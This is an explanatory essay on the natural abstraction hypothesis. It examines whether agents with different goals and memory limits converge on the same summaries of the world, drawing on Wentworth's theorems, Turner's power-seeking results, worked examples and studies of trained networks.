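More memory makes this disagreement less important. As long as both quantities get some bits, their allocations differ by half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the weights, which here is always two bits. An agent with 40 bits should use 21 for one quantity and 19 for the other, and even the wrong split would leave errors too small to matter for most purposes. The memory objection is therefore strongest for agents whose memory is small compared with f(X).

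Different splits don't always mean different concepts. An agent with three bits for A and one for B has both quantities in its model, as does an agent with the opposite split, but they record them with different precision. Wentworth makes a related distinction between realising that a variable exists and knowing its value. People who never look at a thermometer can still have the concept of temperature. But this doesn't hold for every goal. An agent that cares only about A + B should spend all four bits on the sum, and one that cares only about A − B should spend them on the difference. Their memories would then share no information, because the sum and the difference are independent.

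Wentworth also pointed out that people can think about a summary without storing it. The typical DNA sequence of a tree species is far too long to memorise, but biologists can refer to it, ask what it would help to predict and look it up when they need it. Similarly, when people first saw wood under a microscope, they concluded that trees are made of cells, not that the things they had called trees weren't really trees. This is a good reply when the information will still be available later, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide now what to remember about a gear that will stop turning tonight.

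*Natural Abstraction* also raises the possibility of concepts so complex that an agent couldn't store even a reference to them, and says that no one has yet built models of how such references work.

### Goals that an agent learns late

An agent that will learn its goal only later has reason to keep more of f(X) than the miller and the mill owner in the earlier examples, who know exactly what they want. This is the idea behind Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, which improves on an older result in cybernetics about systems that control other systems. In the theorem, an agent observes some data, stores a message about it, then learns its task and acts. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the message must distinguish any two observations that give different probabilities for the state of the system the tasks are about.

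The smallest message that does this is f*, the summary that serves many agents with different goals. Here a single agent needs f* because it doesn't yet know which of those goals it will have.

The tasks don't always have to be very varied to require the whole summary. Suppose the mill owner doesn't know whether each degree will cost £2 or £3, and so may need either ω + 2T or ω + 3T, where ω is the speed and T is the temperature. An owner who stores both mixtures exactly can subtract one from the other to get T, and then work out ω. In general, k different mixtures of this sort are usually enough to recover a summary of k numbers.

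Limited memory weakens the argument. If an agent in the four-bit example is equally likely to care mostly about A or mostly about B, the average weights are equal and it should give each quantity two bits. If it has a 90% chance of caring mostly about A, the average weights are 14.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and it should use about 2.6 bits for A and 1.4 for B. Learning goals late therefore makes agents keep the same information only to the extent that they expect the same goals.

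The theorem also doesn't fully determine an agent's concepts. *Natural Abstraction* notes that the stored message can be an arbitrary label. An agent needs to know which probabilities go with message 17, for example, but this knowledge can be built into the rest of the agent rather than the message. So two agents can distinguish exactly the same cases while representing them in completely different ways.

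### Means that many goals share

Agents that know their final goals may still need the same means, even if those goals differ. In the strategy game StarCraft, players mine minerals and gas and spend them on buildings and troops. One player may plan to attack within a few minutes while another wants a large fleet later, but both need to know how many minerals they have. Plans still affect what is worth tracking, since a very early attack may need no gas. One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* described the natural abstraction hypothesis as a result of this kind. If a few levers control most long-term conditions in an environment, agents with many different long-term goals will all want to control them.

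Agents with different goals can agree completely when they need the same means to reach them. One example in *Natural Abstraction* is like a locked room in which different agents want different things. The lock has one of four colours and one of five shapes, and all 20 combinations are equally likely. A scout looks at the lock and sends a message to the agent, who then chooses a key. A key that matches the colour opens the lock 99% of the time, and a key that matches the shape always opens it.

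If the scout can send only four different messages, every agent should want to hear the colour. Reporting the shape would mean using one message for two shapes, and the door would then open only 80% of the time. With five messages, every agent should want to hear the shape instead, because the door will then always open. Both results hold whatever the agents want from the room.

Colour and shape are independent, so an agent with room for four messages and one with room for five would keep unrelated information, even if they had the same goal. Here a difference in memory changes what an agent keeps, as differences in goals are supposed to do under the goal-relativity objection.

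Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking make the idea of shared means more precise. Suppose a door on the left leads to one prize and a door on the right leads to a choice of three others. If each of the four prizes is equally likely to be a person's favourite, there is a three in four chance that the right door is the better choice for them. Turner's theorems generalise this, showing that under certain symmetry assumptions, more goals are best served by options that keep more outcomes available.

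*Natural Abstraction* applies this to summaries by treating the choice of what to remember as a first move and the choice of what to do as a second. A summary that lets the agent bring about more outcomes is then better for more goals. One of the theorems compares two summaries by the sets of outcomes they make attainable. Suppose the set for summary A contains n suitably separate copies of the set for summary B, differing only in which outcomes are which. Then the probability that A is a best choice and B isn't is at least n times the probability that B is and A isn't. This doesn't make A n times as likely to be a best choice overall, because both may be equally good for many goals.

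The theorem requires a probability distribution over goals that stays the same when outcomes are swapped. Evolution and training don't produce goals with this symmetry. If nearly everyone who reaches the two doors has evolved to want the prize on the left, nearly everyone should go left, however many prizes are on the right.

### Concepts that agents pick up when they need them

Wentworth accepts that agents will use different subsets of the natural abstractions. In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, he said that a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only over time. Humans can't see infrared light, microwaves or radio waves, for example, but these became useful concepts as people's abilities grew. A commenter added that deafblind people have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma.

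This reply concerns what agents can learn, not what they will learn. The miller could learn to track the gear's temperature but has no reason to unless it starts to affect the flour. Two very capable agents with different goals might therefore use largely different concepts throughout their lives, though each could easily learn the other's if it had to.

Some agents aren't capable enough to form certain concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a tarantula, which would still have no concept of Bulgaria after being shown lectures on Bulgarian history. Some concepts might likewise be too detailed for human minds.

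How an agent learns may matter as well as how large it is. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update discussed training methods that improve a neural network in small steps. If a skill requires 1,000 pieces of machinery that are useless until all are in place, such a method has to find the whole arrangement by luck, and the expected number of steps is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn the skill in useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, the number is exponential only in 50. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but if it is right, an agent may fail to learn a concept it badly needs because no part of the concept is useful by itself.

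### Reasoning that is cheap and correct

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth said that an agent that avoids natural abstractions can either reason about the world in low-level detail, which is correct but takes a great deal of computation, or use abstractions that don't match the world and make wrong predictions. He said that efficient and correct reasoning "routes through natural abstractions", although different systems may use different ones.

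This rules out many models. Nobody could run a mill by simulating every atom in it, or by using a summary that ignored both speed and heat. But how accurate an agent's model needs to be depends on its goals. Someone building a bridge can use Newton's theory of gravity, which is much simpler than Einstein's. Satellite navigation has to allow for relativity because the clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, enough to cause errors of about 11 kilometres. *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly observes that general relativity may be objectively the right way to think about gravity, yet an agent may pursue only goals for which Newtonian mechanics is enough.

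A single dial showing the mixture ω + 2T would be easier for the mill owner to read than separate instruments for speed and temperature, and exactly as useful. But if the price of lubricant rose, the owner would need a new dial, whereas someone with separate readings could just change one number in a sum. Separate readings therefore take less effort overall for agents that face many tasks or changing ones, but not for an agent with one fixed task. This is why Wentworth says that an agent's goals and environment have to reward general-purpose capabilities.

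### How different two goals have to be

*Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion from a researcher, Alex, that small changes to a utility function would change an agent's abstractions only slightly, and that changing the abstractions a lot would require exponentially different utility functions. The post gives no way to measure how much two goals or two sets of abstractions differ.

The four-bit example fits this suggestion surprisingly well. An agent that cares equally about A and B should split its memory evenly between them. Moving one bit from B to A requires weighting A 16 times as heavily as B, and moving two requires 256 times, so the ratio has to grow exponentially for the split to change steadily.

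In other cases, a tiny change in goals can completely change the best summary. Suppose there are two independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and an agent can remember only one bit. It gets 51 points for guessing the first fact correctly and 49 for the second. It should remember the first, which gives it 75.5 points on average. If the points were swapped, it should remember the second instead.

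However, it loses just one point by remembering the wrong fact. More generally, if the values two goals give to any outcome differ by at most ε, then the values they give to any summary also differ by at most ε. An agent with one goal that uses the summary best suited to the other can therefore lose at most 2ε. Slightly different goals may favour very different summaries, but only when the choice between those summaries hardly matters.

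The suggestion is less convincing for goals that ignore something altogether. The miller gives no weight to the gear's temperature, and the person with cold hands gives none to its speed. The ratios between their weights are infinite, although neither goal is strange. If ratios of weights are the right measure of difference, many ordinary goals are already as far apart as possible.

Another discussion of the hypothesis used a simple model in which two agents have opposed preferences over detailed states but want the same outcome in a coarse summary. There are six detailed states, a to f. One agent likes a best, then b, then c, and the other has the reverse order, but both greatly prefer any of these three to d, e or f. If a summary records only whether the state is in the first three or the last three, both agents want the first three.

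A critic asked what would happen if the agents were a person and a flatworm. Let a be the person's ideal world, b the world as it is, and c the flatworm's ideal world. The person wouldn't stop trying to improve the world just because the flatworm was content with it. Whether the coarse summary is good enough depends on how much the person's values for a, b and c differ. If the person values them at 10, 9 and 8, and all other states at 0, a random choice among a, b and c is worth 9 on average. If the values are 10, 1 and 0.5, it is worth less than 4, and the person has a strong reason to use a finer summary.

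### Exact results about agreement between goals

Without further assumptions, the same summary is rarely best for every goal. *Natural Abstraction* shows that if utility functions can take any form, no summary is better for every goal than a different, non-trivial summary with the same number of messages. If all the goals concern one distant system, the summary f* serves all of them perfectly. But when an agent has room for fewer messages than f* uses, no summary of a given size is best for every goal.

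Agents can agree more strongly when the world limits how actions can affect outcomes, as the lock does. In another example from the post, all agents prefer the same summary if they have 4 messages, disagree if they have between 5 and 13, and agree again at 14. With an intermediate number, each agent wants to use the extra messages for the outcome it likes best. These extra messages add little value, though, and the best larger summaries are all more detailed versions of the one with 4. Agents could therefore share a coarse set of concepts and differ only in how they refine it, which is close to what Wentworth expects of the real world. But the author designed the example to behave this way, and the post leaves open which conditions would produce such behaviour in realistic environments.

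One could also ask for agreement among most goals instead of all of them. This turns out to be awkward, because majorities can go round in circles. Suppose there are three equally likely goals and three summaries:

| Goal | Best summary | Next best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Among three summaries, A can be better than B for two goals out of three, B better than C for two, and C better than A for two, so a majority vote doesn't identify a most natural summary. *Natural Abstraction* reports cycles like this even when the distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike. It avoids them by ranking summaries either by their average value across goals or by how often each is the best available.

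The post calls its general conclusion, that most agents prefer some abstractions to others, a very weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also lists what the model leaves out. States have no internal structure, so there is no distance between things and no noise that builds up over distance. The only limit on agents' thinking is the number of messages, and they always act optimally on what they remember. These results therefore haven't yet been combined with the Telephone theorem. Combining them would require a model in which noise first reduces X to f(X), and agents with limited memory and realistic goals then choose what to keep.

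### Evidence from trained networks

In his 2025 update, Wentworth describes two ways to make progress. One starts with physical systems and looks for properties that make certain summaries uniquely suitable. His standard example is still the box of gas, which he expects a human, an alien and a superintelligence to summarize in the same way. The other trains neural networks on data from the physical world and looks for similarities in how they represent it. He says he understands the second approach less well, and that natural latents reveal much more about what information a system needs to pass on than about how to represent it.

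One commenter on the update suggested that people like diagrams with a few boxes and arrows because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody can draw a simple diagram that explains why methanol freezes at −98 °C instead of −96 °C, so textbooks don't include one. If the commenter is right, the form of these summaries partly reflects the limits of human memory, and a mind with more memory might not need it.

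Another critic argued in early 2026 that even the summary of a gas depends on choices by the observer. For example, the usual definition of a gas's entropy requires dividing a continuous range of molecular states into cells, and physics doesn't determine how large the cells should be. This objection matters little here because, once the cells are small, changing their size only adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't affect whether energy, volume and particle number are conserved. The critic's stronger point is that the standard calculation assumes particles that hardly interact, which makes the gas an unusually easy case.

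Some machine-learning researchers claim that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on the same model of reality. If true, this would be direct evidence that goals matter little. The critic replied that the data are less varied than they look. People photograph what interests them, using cameras designed for human eyes, and write about the same things. Networks may therefore agree because they have all learned from human records. The critic suspects that networks trained only on protein folding or astronomical data would develop very different concepts. So agreement between existing networks is weak evidence about agents with inhuman goals, though such differences wouldn't refute Wentworth, who expects agents in different environments to use different parts of the list.

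*Natural Abstractions* cites a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which small networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. So before attributing a difference between two networks to their goals, a researcher would need to know how much networks with the same goal differ. A good experiment would train many networks on the same physical data, give some of them tasks that no human cares about, and check whether those networks differ from the rest more than the rest differ from each other.
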